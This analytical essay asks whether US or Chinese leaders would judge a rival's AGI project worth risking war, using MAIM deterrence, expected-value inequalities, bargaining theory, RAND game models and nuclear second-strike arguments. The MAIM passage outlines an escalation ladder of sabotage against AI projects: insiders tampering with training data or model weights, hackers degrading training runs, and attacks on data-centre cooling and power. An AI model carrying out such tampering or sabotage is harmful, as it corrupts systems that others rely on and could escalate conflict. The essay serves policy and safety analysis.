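# Whether National Leaders Would Judge a Rival's AGI Project Worth Risking War

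## The question and what a leader would have to believe

Since 2025, security analysts have argued over whether one great power would attack another's artificial intelligence (AI) projects to stop it from gaining an overwhelming lead. In the scenario they consider, intelligence officials tell a national leader that a rival state is close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across most cognitive tasks. The leader can order an attack on the project, threaten one, or let the work continue, and must choose without knowing what the finished system would allow the rival to do.

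Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, put this choice to the US government in a 2026 report, *Superpowers and AGI*. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he proposed that if China were about to build AGI first, the United States should try sabotage, by physical infiltration or cyberattack, partly because cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He put missiles and bombs last because they carried the most risk of escalation. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that Stokes also wanted the government to begin preparing drills. A president who ordered the bombing would have to believe that a Chinese AGI was worse than the risk of war with China. A threat to bomb depends on the same belief, since Chinese officials have little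 reason to halt a project over a threat they expect no president to carry out.

### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ slightly. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, requires human-level performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the threshold at the level of the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The worst fears concern superintelligence, so a leader who hears that a rival has nearly reached AGI must still judge whether and how soon superintelligence would follow.

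A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can get its way over every rival, including nuclear-armed states, and keep that position. Analysts dispute whether any AI could deliver one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that there is a danger of war either way, because an adversary that perceives a severe enough threat may act on it even if the advantage is technically impossible. They add that such an adversary could judge that keeping its sovereignty is worth the risk of nuclear war.

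A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. A state that bombs airfields because it expects an invasion tomorrow acts pre-emptively, while one that bombs a half-built reactor acts preventively. An attack on an unfinished AI project is also preventive, although some advocates of such attacks call them "preemption".

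A threat is credible to the extent that its target believes the other side would carry it out. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that deterrence over AI requires the target to believe that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threatening state needs both the ability to do the damage and the will to follow through. Ability depends on hackers, missiles and the layout of data centres, while will depends largely on what the leader thinks the country or regime would lose if the rival succeeded.

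### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known scheme that depends on leaders believing the stakes are very high. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first.

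Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival's superintelligence project could threaten other states' survival in two ways. If the rival keeps control of the superintelligence, it could gain a "strategic monopoly", in which the nuclear balance collapses and other states are at its mercy. (Under "subnuclear dominance", by contrast, the rival could subdue adversaries by other means while nuclear deterrence still worked.) If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. In their view, other states will therefore disable the project before it is finished, and a government that foresees this will not attempt one. They say the major powers are already in this position, and they recommend steps to make it more stable.

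Hendrycks and colleagues list the possible attacks in order of escalation. The first is espionage, to learn what the rival is building. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or with model weights, the numbers that encode what a system has learned, and hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. The third is open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants. Physical strikes on data centres come next, which they think some leaders may contemplate but will probably not need. The last step is broader hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. They doubt that a state could protect itself by building data centres underground. These could take three to five times as long to build, would raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and would remain vulnerable to hackers and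 insiders.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only in part. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, stress that it does not depend on retaliation. A president who has just suffered a nuclear strike has already seen what missiles can do. Under MAIM, the threatening state has to move first, against a project that has not yet hurt anyone, so its leader has to act on a forecast. The decision therefore depends far more on the leader's estimate of the stakes. Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. In support, they note that many analysts in the US national security establishment know the arguments, and they assume that Chinese analysts are just as alert. But analysts can know the arguments without their head of state being convinced. Critics also object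 that no clear event would trigger an attack.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has tried to put numbers on the chain. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the case in which the United States leads and splits the MAIM argument into three claims:

- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely, in his view).
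- Given that expectation, China attacks the American project (about 60 per cent).
- Given both, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplied together, these come to about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgement. The second, 60 per cent, is Delaney's estimate that Chinese attacks of any sort would delay American AI by at least six months. His list runs from cyberattacks through the assassination of researchers and missile strikes to nuclear detonations high above the United States. He thinks the severe options much less likely than the mild ones, so 60 per cent is well above the chance he would give to China going to war.

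### The test an attack has to pass

A short inequality shows which beliefs matter. Let q be the leader's probability that the rival's project, if left alone, would bring the feared result, and let V be the loss if it did. Let s be the share of that danger that an attack would remove, and C the expected cost of attacking, including escalation. A leader who does nothing expects to lose q × V. A leader who attacks still bears the danger that the attack leaves in place, q × (1 − s) × V, and pays C on top. Subtracting one from the other, the attack is worth it only if

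q × s × V > C.

RAND's researchers reached a similar list of variables by a different method. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes a later version of the Burdette and Demelash study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). In the passage he quotes, the key variables are the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive strategies, their costs, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. Effectiveness is s, cost is C, and the other two affect q and V.

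Suppose a leader sets q at 0.4, s at 0.8, V at 100 and C at 30, with V and C in the same arbitrary unit of harm. The left side is then 32, just above C, so the attack passes the test. A modest change to any one of these beliefs can reverse the result.

| Belief | q × s × V | C | Attack worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 32 | 30 | Yes |
| q falls from 0.40 to 0.35 | 28 | 30 | No |
| s falls from 0.80 to 0.70 | 28 | 30 | No |
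| V falls from 100 to 90 | 28.8 | 30 | No |
| C rises from 30 to 35 | 32 | 35 | No |

Each of these numbers combines several guesses. Patell and Guest list three things an adversary of the United States might be unsure about: whether AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use the advantage to crush its adversaries. An adversary that gives each of these, in turn, a probability of three in four gets a q of about 0.42, and the attack passes with 33.75 against 30. At seven in ten for each, q drops to about 0.34 and the attack fails, with 27.4 against 30. An adversary that also fears the United States will lose control of its AI has to add that danger to q, and Washington's promises of good behaviour do not reduce it.

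The cost side is just as sensitive to small changes in the leader's estimates. Suppose that the attack's direct costs are 10, that a general war would cost 200, and that the leader puts the chance of such a war at 10 per cent. C is then 10 + 0.10 × 200, or 30. At 12 per cent, C is 34, and the attack is no longer worth its cost. Nobody has the data to tell a 10 per cent risk of war between nuclear powers from a 12 per cent one.

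V is enormous for a leader who fears for the country's survival, but a nuclear war threatens survival too, so such a leader would not attack whatever the risk. If the leader considers the two disasters equally bad and ignores the smaller costs, V cancels out of the inequality, and the attack is worthwhile to the leader whenever q × s is greater than the chance that it starts a nuclear war. With the numbers above, this leader would accept a risk of up to 32 per cent. The RAND passage that Clark quotes includes the same condition. It says that leaders might gamble if they think force can prevent a decisive shift in power without escalating to a general war "that could guarantee the same fate".

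A published model of the nuclear case has the same shape. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) the prize that would justify a nuclear first strike has to exceed

V* = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π,

where π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D the destruction that follows if it does not, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. Each extra unit of D raises the threshold by a ninth of a unit if π is 0.9, and by a full unit if π is 0.5. Fear of retaliation therefore restrains an attacker much more when the first strike is unreliable. In the worked case for AI the corresponding threshold is C / (q × s), or 93.75, just under the 100 that the leader stands to lose.

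The test also has to be applied separately to each rung of the MAIM ladder. If the same leader could order covert cyber sabotage that removes only a fifth of the danger at a cost of 3, the benefit would be 0.4 × 0.2 × 100, or 8, for a net gain of 5. Bombing the data centres gains only 2, so the leader should prefer sabotage even though bombing beats doing nothing. A government that sabotages a rival's training run has therefore revealed little about whether it would risk war to stop the project, because sabotage passes the test at much lower stakes. In this example, stakes of 37.5 would be enough.

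The inequality shows what a leader who orders an attack must, in effect, believe. Leaders do not make such calculations, however, and the inequality leaves out the option of waiting to learn more.

### The United States and China

Rendall and colleagues name China and the United States as the countries at the forefront of AI development. These two are the most likely to have projects that frighten each other, and both have nuclear weapons, so each could respond to an attack with catastrophic force. Either could be the attacker. Delaney considers a Chinese attack in response to an American lead, while Stokes considers an American attack in response to a Chinese one. Delaney also thinks that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

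Nuclear weapons affect both sides of the inequality. They raise C, because an attack on a nuclear power's territory could end in nuclear war. They also lower V as long as the leader trusts them, because a country that can still retaliate is hard to subjugate however good its rival's AI is. A leader who comes to believe that AI will neutralise the deterrent has a reason to act while it still works. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either government going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", and they expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they also allow that a government might take the risk, since they read the Cuban missile crisis as a case in which the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

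### Evidence about a choice no one has made

No outsider can observe a leader's q or V, so the evidence is indirect. Formal theory shows which beliefs would make an attack rational. Burdette and Demelash, reasoning from three scenarios, judge the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms, though higher for a state trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than for one trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race using game theory and finds that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Such results depend on the beliefs and payoffs the modeller assumes. Technical studies of what superhuman AI could do to a rival help estimate how large V should be, but a leader may disagree with them or never see them.

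Speeches and official readouts, the summaries that governments issue after a leader's meeting or address, are more direct evidence of what the people who would decide think, but they are written for an audience. Commission reports and company advocacy can show which arguments are in circulation, and a record of who briefs a leader can show which of them reach the leader, but company executives have a financial interest in how governments see the race. Budgets and export controls are stronger evidence than words because they require some sacrifice, though far less than a war would.

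Leaders have had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme, but they understood the effects of nuclear weapons much better than anyone understands those of superintelligence. Simulations can pose the AI question directly. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on RAND exercises in which participants confront an AGI crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor, though the participants do not face the real consequences of their choices. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes whether world leaders would actually pursue aggressive sabotage as an open research question, and so far as the public record shows, no leader has yet had to make that decision.

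## Theory: when fear of a rival's rise makes war rational

Political scientists have a standard explanation of why a state might attack a rival that has not yet harmed it. It starts from a puzzle in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments could avoid those losses by agreeing beforehand to whatever division of territory or influence the war would produce. Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 30 to each side (half of 100, less 20), so both should prefer any deal that gives each more than 30. Many such deals exist, and a theory of war between rational states has to explain why the two governments fail to reach one.

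Fearon gave two main answers. The first is that governments know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and they have reasons to bluff, so the two sides may disagree about how a war would end and therefore about what a fair deal is. The second, the commitment problem, applies even when both sides have the same information. Both sides may prefer some deal to war, but one side will later have the power and the incentive to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

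### How the commitment problem leads to war

Suppose a declining state and a rising state divide something valuable every year, such as influence over a region. They are equally strong today, but the rising state will be much stronger by next year. To avoid a war now, it promises to keep sharing equally. Next year, however, it will be able to demand nearly everything by threatening a war it would probably win. The declining state's leader foresees this and gives the promise little weight. The rising state's leader may be sincere, but cannot bind a successor or prove that success will not change the government's aims.

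The rising state can try to compensate the declining state in advance, but the most it can give up this year is the whole of this year's good. If the declining state expects to lose more than that in later years, even after subtracting the damage a war would do, no offer is enough. Its leader then does better to fight while the odds are still even.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced several kinds of war to this one mechanism, which he described as a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. He included disputes over things that themselves confer power, such as a strategic hill. An advanced AI project also belongs in this category, since a government that lets its rival finish one may be giving up what decides all later bargains.

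### The condition in numbers

A simplified version of the model uses five quantities. The disputed good is worth 1 a year, and F is the total weight that the declining state's leader gives to all later years. (A leader who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year has an F of 10.) The declining state would win a war with probability p today and p′ after the shift, and the shift happens with probability q. The cost of war, c, is in the same units as the good, so a c of 2 equals two years of it.

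A state that fights now expects p × (1 + F) − c. A state that waits can receive at most 1 this year. After that, its share follows its chance of winning, so the later years are worth F × [q × p′ + (1 − q) × p]. Subtracting one from the other, war beats waiting only if

F × q × (p − p′) > (1 − p) + c.

The left side is the expected loss of future bargaining power. On the right, 1 − p is the advantage of accepting the whole good this year over fighting for it, and c is the cost of the war.

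If F is 10, p is 0.5, p′ is 0.1 and c is 2, the left side is 4 × q and the right side is 2.5, so war is rational only if q exceeds 0.625. A leader who sees a 60 per cent chance that the rival's project will shift the balance should therefore wait, even though the shift would leave the country with a one in ten chance of winning a later war. This threshold holds only if victory ends the danger permanently. If an attack would remove only 80 per cent of the danger, the threshold rises to about 0.78.

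The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the same fall takes eight years, so the chance of winning drops by 0.05 a year. A leader who delays the war a year loses 10 × 0.05, or 0.5. In exchange, the rising state can hand over the whole good for that year, which is worth 0.5 more than fighting for it at even odds, and the cost of the war is also delayed a year. Waiting is therefore slightly better than fighting, and the same is true in each following year.

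Nuclear weapons change the result far more. Suppose the leader is certain that the shift will come, so q is 1. Let c equal 1 + 100 × r, where r is the risk that the war turns nuclear and 100 represents the loss of a hundred years' worth of the disputed good. The condition becomes 4 > 1.5 + 100 × r, so war is rational only if r is below 2.5 per cent. If q is 0.5, r has to be below 0.5 per cent.

### Burdette and Demelash's assessment

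Burdette and Demelash applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in a May 2025 RAND working paper. They assume rapid technical progress and ask how it would affect relations between states. The four variables in the paper's later version, which Clark quotes, closely match the terms of the condition.

| Variable | Terms it affects | When the pressure to attack is greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | q, p − p′ and F | The shift looks likely, large, fast and lasting |
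| Effectiveness of prevention | s, the share of the danger removed | An attack would stop the project and not merely delay it |
| Cost of prevention | c | Retaliation and escalation look unlikely |
| Perceived inevitability of conflict | c, less the cost of a later war | The leader expects to have to fight anyway |

A leader who sees an even chance of war with the rival even without attacking now can expect half the losses of a war by waiting. In the worked example, this reduces the extra losses from fighting now from 2 to about 1 and lowers the threshold for q from 0.625 to 0.375. Leaders who regard the other country as a permanent enemy may therefore favour an attack on much weaker evidence about its AI.

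According to the passages in Clark's newsletter, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first country's lead to last. Clark infers that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, governments that are behind will think they have time to catch up. If AI systems start to improve themselves and the military balance shifts within months, those governments may conclude that they have only one chance to act.

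The main finding of the RAND research is that war is unlikely, but likelier to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and its wording changed between versions. The working paper by Burdette and Demelash compares preventive *wars*. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* compares preventive *attacks*, though it still gives its judgement of low probability for war. The difference matters because a government could damage a data centre without a war following. A low estimate for war is therefore compatible with a much higher one for sabotage, and with Delaney's estimate of 60 per cent for a Chinese campaign that could consist entirely of cyberattacks.

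The condition suggests why a state with a monopoly might be the more likely attacker. Its leader has already seen what AGI can do, and so has less need to guess at q. It also starts from a stronger position, and its own AGI might lower the cost of disabling the rival's project. If it would win a war today with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.5 once the rival caught up, the drop of 0.4 is the same as before, but the threshold for q falls from 0.625 to 0.525. If AGI also halves the cost of the war, the threshold is 0.275. By contrast, a state that wants to stop someone else's monopoly has little evidence that the rival's project matters while the project is still weak enough to attack safely.

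However, the model treats every unit of bargaining power as equally valuable, so falling from dominance to parity is as bad as falling from parity to near-helplessness. Most leaders would probably find the second fall much worse. Parity with China would disappoint an American president, but a government in Beijing could collapse if it became helpless. If that difference is large enough, the state that is behind has the stronger motive for war, despite its worse odds and weaker evidence.

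The RAND paper also recommends making attacks less rewarding. If AGI depends on very large computing facilities, it proposes dispersing, hardening and duplicating the data centres so that no single strike could stop the project. This reduces s for a potential attacker. It also works against the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), which depends on projects remaining easy to sabotage.

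### The case that the danger is greater

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford, argues that the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence also give rivals a reason to attack. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, care above all about their survival, and understand what superintelligence would mean. Katzke and Futerman point out that if China and Russia are equally rational and well informed, they would see an American project as a threat to their existence.

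Their requirements for a decisive military advantage closely resemble the conditions under which bargaining fails. Superintelligence would have to produce a large, sudden increase in military power, since rivals could match a gradual one, and it would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. In the terms used above, the shift has to be fast and p′ has to be close to zero.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a country could race to build superintelligence without a significant risk of great-power conflict in only three cases. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but this contradicts the assumption that they are well informed. The country might keep its project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think this is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might believe that they can win the race themselves, in which case no country is assured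 of winning.

They also consider the objection that a nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as the rival's success. They reply that the attacker might expect to keep the war limited. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and it might reason that the United States would also want to avoid a full nuclear exchange. Non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because leaders would expect a milder response. In effect, they claim that some leaders would set r very low. In the worked example, even leaders who were certain of the shift would need to keep r under 2.5 per cent, which demands great confidence about a strike on another nuclear power's territory.

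Katzke and Futerman say that they assume the premises of the race and do not defend them. Their argument shows that a person who holds those premises should expect a serious danger of war, but not that any head of state holds them. If leaders doubt that superintelligence is possible or near, the argument fails at its first step.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, put much more weight on that possibility. They add that cyberattacks might fail to disable a rival's programme, which would leave strikes on a nuclear-armed country's data centres as the remaining option. They also argue that leaders too sceptical to start a preventive war may be too sceptical to guard against losing control of AI.

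Rendall and his co-authors cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as their reason for not ruling out an attack, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. President Kennedy had photographs of the Soviet missiles, whose effects everyone understood, and he began with a naval blockade, which left the Soviet leadership a way to back down. A leader worried about an AI project would probably have neither comparable evidence nor as clear a demand to make. Rendall and his co-authors do say that an attack would be especially likely if a rival's leading systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, and seeing this happen would give the leader some of the missing evidence.

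They also describe ways war could start without anyone deciding on a preventive attack. Analysts can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles and aircraft, so two governments may each believe that they would win. This is Fearon's problem of private information. One side may also have secretly compromised the other's systems, leaving the victim overconfident in a crisis. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between China and the United States, and an AI race would add to the tension there. Even an unfounded fear that AI could enable a disarming nuclear strike might make governments quicker to fire.

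Fearon himself doubts that the shift would be large. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, is about whether AI could overturn nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If he is right, p′ stays close to p. With p′ at 0.4 instead of 0.1, the left side of the condition cannot exceed 1, so no value of q justifies a war that costs 2. Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can yet define it constructively, and that a danger that is hard to picture is not necessarily improbable.

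*Against racing to AGI* supports Fearon's conclusion with a different argument. If AI improves in many small steps, a system that would overwhelm today's armed forces might give no decisive advantage over a competitor only one step behind. Each government would then need a long lead before the other had reason to fear it, and long leads may be hard to build. Katzke and Futerman would agree that gradual progress removes the decisive advantage. The two sides disagree mostly about how sudden the progress will be, which game theory cannot settle.

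### RAND's models of the race

RAND has published two game-theoretic models of competition between the United States and China over AGI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study the decision to speed up development. Two identical countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x, below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose K, which represents harm from misuse, loss of control or instability between great powers.

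If its rival is cautious, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses K. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20. The table shows one country's expected payoff for two values of the shared cost.

| Shared cost and own choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| K = 10, cautious | 60 | 30 |
| K = 10, accelerated | 70 | 50 |
| K = 30, cautious | 60 | 10 |
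| K = 30, accelerated | 50 | 30 |

When K is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and end up with 50 each instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a reason to defect although both would gain from cooperating. When K is 30, a country that trusts its rival to be cautious also prefers caution. Mutual caution is then stable, but so is a mutual race, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar structure when they call the race a "trust dilemma". They believe the shared danger is large and states would race only from fear that others were racing.

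Abraham and colleagues also model a game of many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. If neither country can punish the other for accelerating, restraint lasts only if caution earns enough extra income while both wait. With K at 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI arriving in each round, a cautious country needs to earn about 1.1 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. At a 50 per cent chance, it needs 10 more. If punishment is possible, the two countries can agree to be cautious and to accelerate permanently once either cheats. This works when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and mutual caution is more profitable in the meantime than mutual acceleration. As AGI gets closer, future punishment matters less, and the countries return to something like the one-round game just when their fears are likely to be greatest.

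Several assumptions limit what the model can show about war. The most important is that neither country can attack. The country that comes second also receives a positive payoff, because it can adopt AGI after its rival develops it. A leader who expected that outcome would have little reason to risk war, while a leader who considered a preventive attack would put B far below zero. The model also gives both governments the same information and the same view of the risks and rewards, which the paper lists as a limitation. Real leaders may differ completely on all three.

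Root gives the United States and China the option that Abraham and colleagues leave out. In Root's starting game, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant choice, so both countries sabotage each other. He then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

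Repeated play worsens competition in Root's model, but Abraham and colleagues find that it can sustain restraint. Because the effect reverses between two reasonable set-ups, it is weak evidence about actual governments. The results are more similar for shared danger, which makes cooperation possible in both models. But Abraham and colleagues stress that each government must know that the other recognises the danger and be able to check that the other is holding back.

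### The values a leader would bring

There is no record of past superintelligence projects from which to estimate q, but scholars can at least argue about it with technical evidence. V is harder to estimate because it depends on what a particular leader cares about. The worked example hides this difficulty by valuing the disputed good at 1 a year. With F at 10, losing the good entirely and forever counts as a loss of 11, while a nuclear war counts as a loss of 100. Those figures suit a leader who thinks the contest is over influence and prosperity. A leader who thinks losing would end the country or regime might regard the two disasters as equally bad, and would then put the loss from nuclear war at 11 too. The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war that each leader would accept, with the other values unchanged.

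| Probability of the shift (q) | Nuclear war costs 100 | Nuclear war costs 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 22.7% |
| 0.75 | 1.5% | 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.375 | 0% | 0% |

Both leaders face the same rival, with the same weapons and AI project, but one would accept about nine times as much nuclear risk as the other, only because they differ in what they believe is at stake. Neither would fight if q were 0.375 or lower.

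Clark points out that if leaders' belief in powerful AI increases the danger of attack, advisers who warn them about it could make war more likely. He notes that most people would still call it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but he thinks that answer is open to dispute. The effect of a warning also depends on which danger the leader takes from it. A leader who becomes convinced that AGI is coming may raise q and V, but one who also becomes convinced that any country could lose control of it may see a reason to cooperate, as in the RAND models with a high shared cost.

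## What a rival's superhuman AI would threaten: survival, primacy or prosperity

A leader considering whether to risk war over a rival's AI might fear for the survival of the state or its government, for the country's leading place in the world, or for its economic position. The first two losses would justify very different risks, and Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, distinguishes between them in his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection. He writes that an attack might appeal strongly to leaders who expect that falling too far behind in AI could threaten "the survival of their state or its position as a leading power".

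In the first worked example, a leader who thought losing the country would be as bad as nuclear war would accept up to a 32 per cent risk of nuclear war. The limit falls to 3.2 per cent for a leader who fears losing first place and considers that a tenth as bad as nuclear war, and to 0.32 per cent for one who fears economic decline and considers it a hundredth as bad, but these fractions are invented.

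### What Washington and Beijing could lose

For the United States, survival is mostly a military question. American governments lose elections and hand over power without the state collapsing, so a president would have little reason to fear for the state unless a rival's AI could neutralise the country's nuclear forces or do comparable damage by other means. China's leaders would probably also count it as defeat if the Communist Party lost power while the state survived, and several features of Party rule may make such a loss more likely.

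One is the Party's dependence on controlling information. Mueller lists four capabilities that enthusiasts attribute to AGI, including tools that could "manipulate and reprogram adversary political systems". Such tools would be more dangerous to a government that relies on censorship than to one that already tolerates hostile media. Chinese regulators seem to treat AI as a political channel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, said that the regulators check the messaging of AI models before release and had checked at least 700.

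The Party also has no routine way to absorb public anger. If a foreign influence campaign turns Americans against a president, they can elect another one, but Chinese citizens cannot vote the Party out. However, it is far from clear that AI could cause a revolt against the Party. Fearon expects AI to spread distrust, and cites the more democratic countries, where social media have already split the public into rival versions of reality. He calls the idea of an AI that could persuade huge majorities of anything its owner wanted "fanciful". Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that people who suspect a message is foreign AI propaganda may become more nationalist. The Party's control of the media would also make it harder for a foreign AI to reach Chinese citizens.

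Finally, the Party bases much of its claim to rule on economic growth and national strength, which political scientists call performance legitimacy. If American AI left Chinese industry far behind, the economic loss could weaken that claim. This would probably happen slowly, and adopting AI would be a much safer remedy than a war that wrecked the economy. Graylin describes a government plan to spread AI through 70 per cent of industry in four or five years and 90 per cent in nine or ten. These arguments about the Party's weak points are inferences from how it governs, and its leaders may not see American AI this way.

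Primacy is a different kind of stake because the United States already has it. If China led in AI, the United States could lose its military position in the western Pacific and the confidence of its allies, whereas an American lead would mostly deny China a position it has not yet reached. But a country can lose first place and remain safe and rich, as Britain did in the twentieth century.

Primacy is also a weak basis for a nuclear threat. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can expect to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of escalation, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea has 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not forced it to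 give them up. If Washington bombed Chinese data centres to protect its primacy while Beijing believed that the Party's survival was at stake, Beijing would have the stronger reason to escalate. Knowing this, Chinese officials could reasonably doubt the American threat. Still, Fearon names Berlin, Cuba and Taiwan among the issues that can make nuclear war more likely, even though neither superpower's survival depended directly on Berlin.

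Economic position alone is the weakest reason to fight. *Against racing to AGI* points out that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI gave the winner no decisive advantage, because other countries might catch up in time. Mueller thinks China might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use. Attacking the American project would then be counterproductive, and China's priority would be espionage.

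The case for risking nuclear war therefore depends mostly on whether a rival's AI would threaten a country's survival. Between two nuclear powers, that depends on whether AI could disarm one of them.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence rests on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In a March 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how a state might defeat a rival's second-strike capability. The state could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build defences that stop the missiles.

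Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that tracking submarines and mobile missiles has always been physically possible but far too expensive. He thinks AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford a constellation of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and laser satellites, which in clear weather can detect even stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would follow the submarines once they were found, and the radar satellites would also search for the trucks that carry Chinese and Russian mobile missiles.

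Winter-Levy doubts this would work. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. The defending navy could sabotage sensors or confuse them by playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Chinese and Russian submarines also tend to stay near home, where their navies can protect them. Lalwani says missile trucks on land keep moving and hide in tunnels and under bridges and netting.

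The attacker also has to find everything at the same moment. Suppose a country has 6 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 106 is about 34 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it is about 90 per cent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of retaliation. In reality the errors would be linked, so one false assumption in the tracking software could make the attacker miss a whole fleet. Fearon stresses that nobody could test such an operation in advance, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chances.

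Winter-Levy notes that for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. The United States still did not attempt a disarming strike, but it was less confident about the rest of the Soviet arsenal. A rival with superhuman AI might be more confident than the United States was.

These replies are strongest if the defender has time to respond. Fearon suggests that a worried state could add decoys, hide weapons on the seabed, or move its submarines into large lakes, where enemy navies could not reach them. Lalwani accepts that very rapid AI progress could change the calculation. China has a smaller arsenal than the United States, so fewer things would have to go right for an attack on it to succeed, and its leaders may find the sceptics' arguments less comforting.

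### Missile defence

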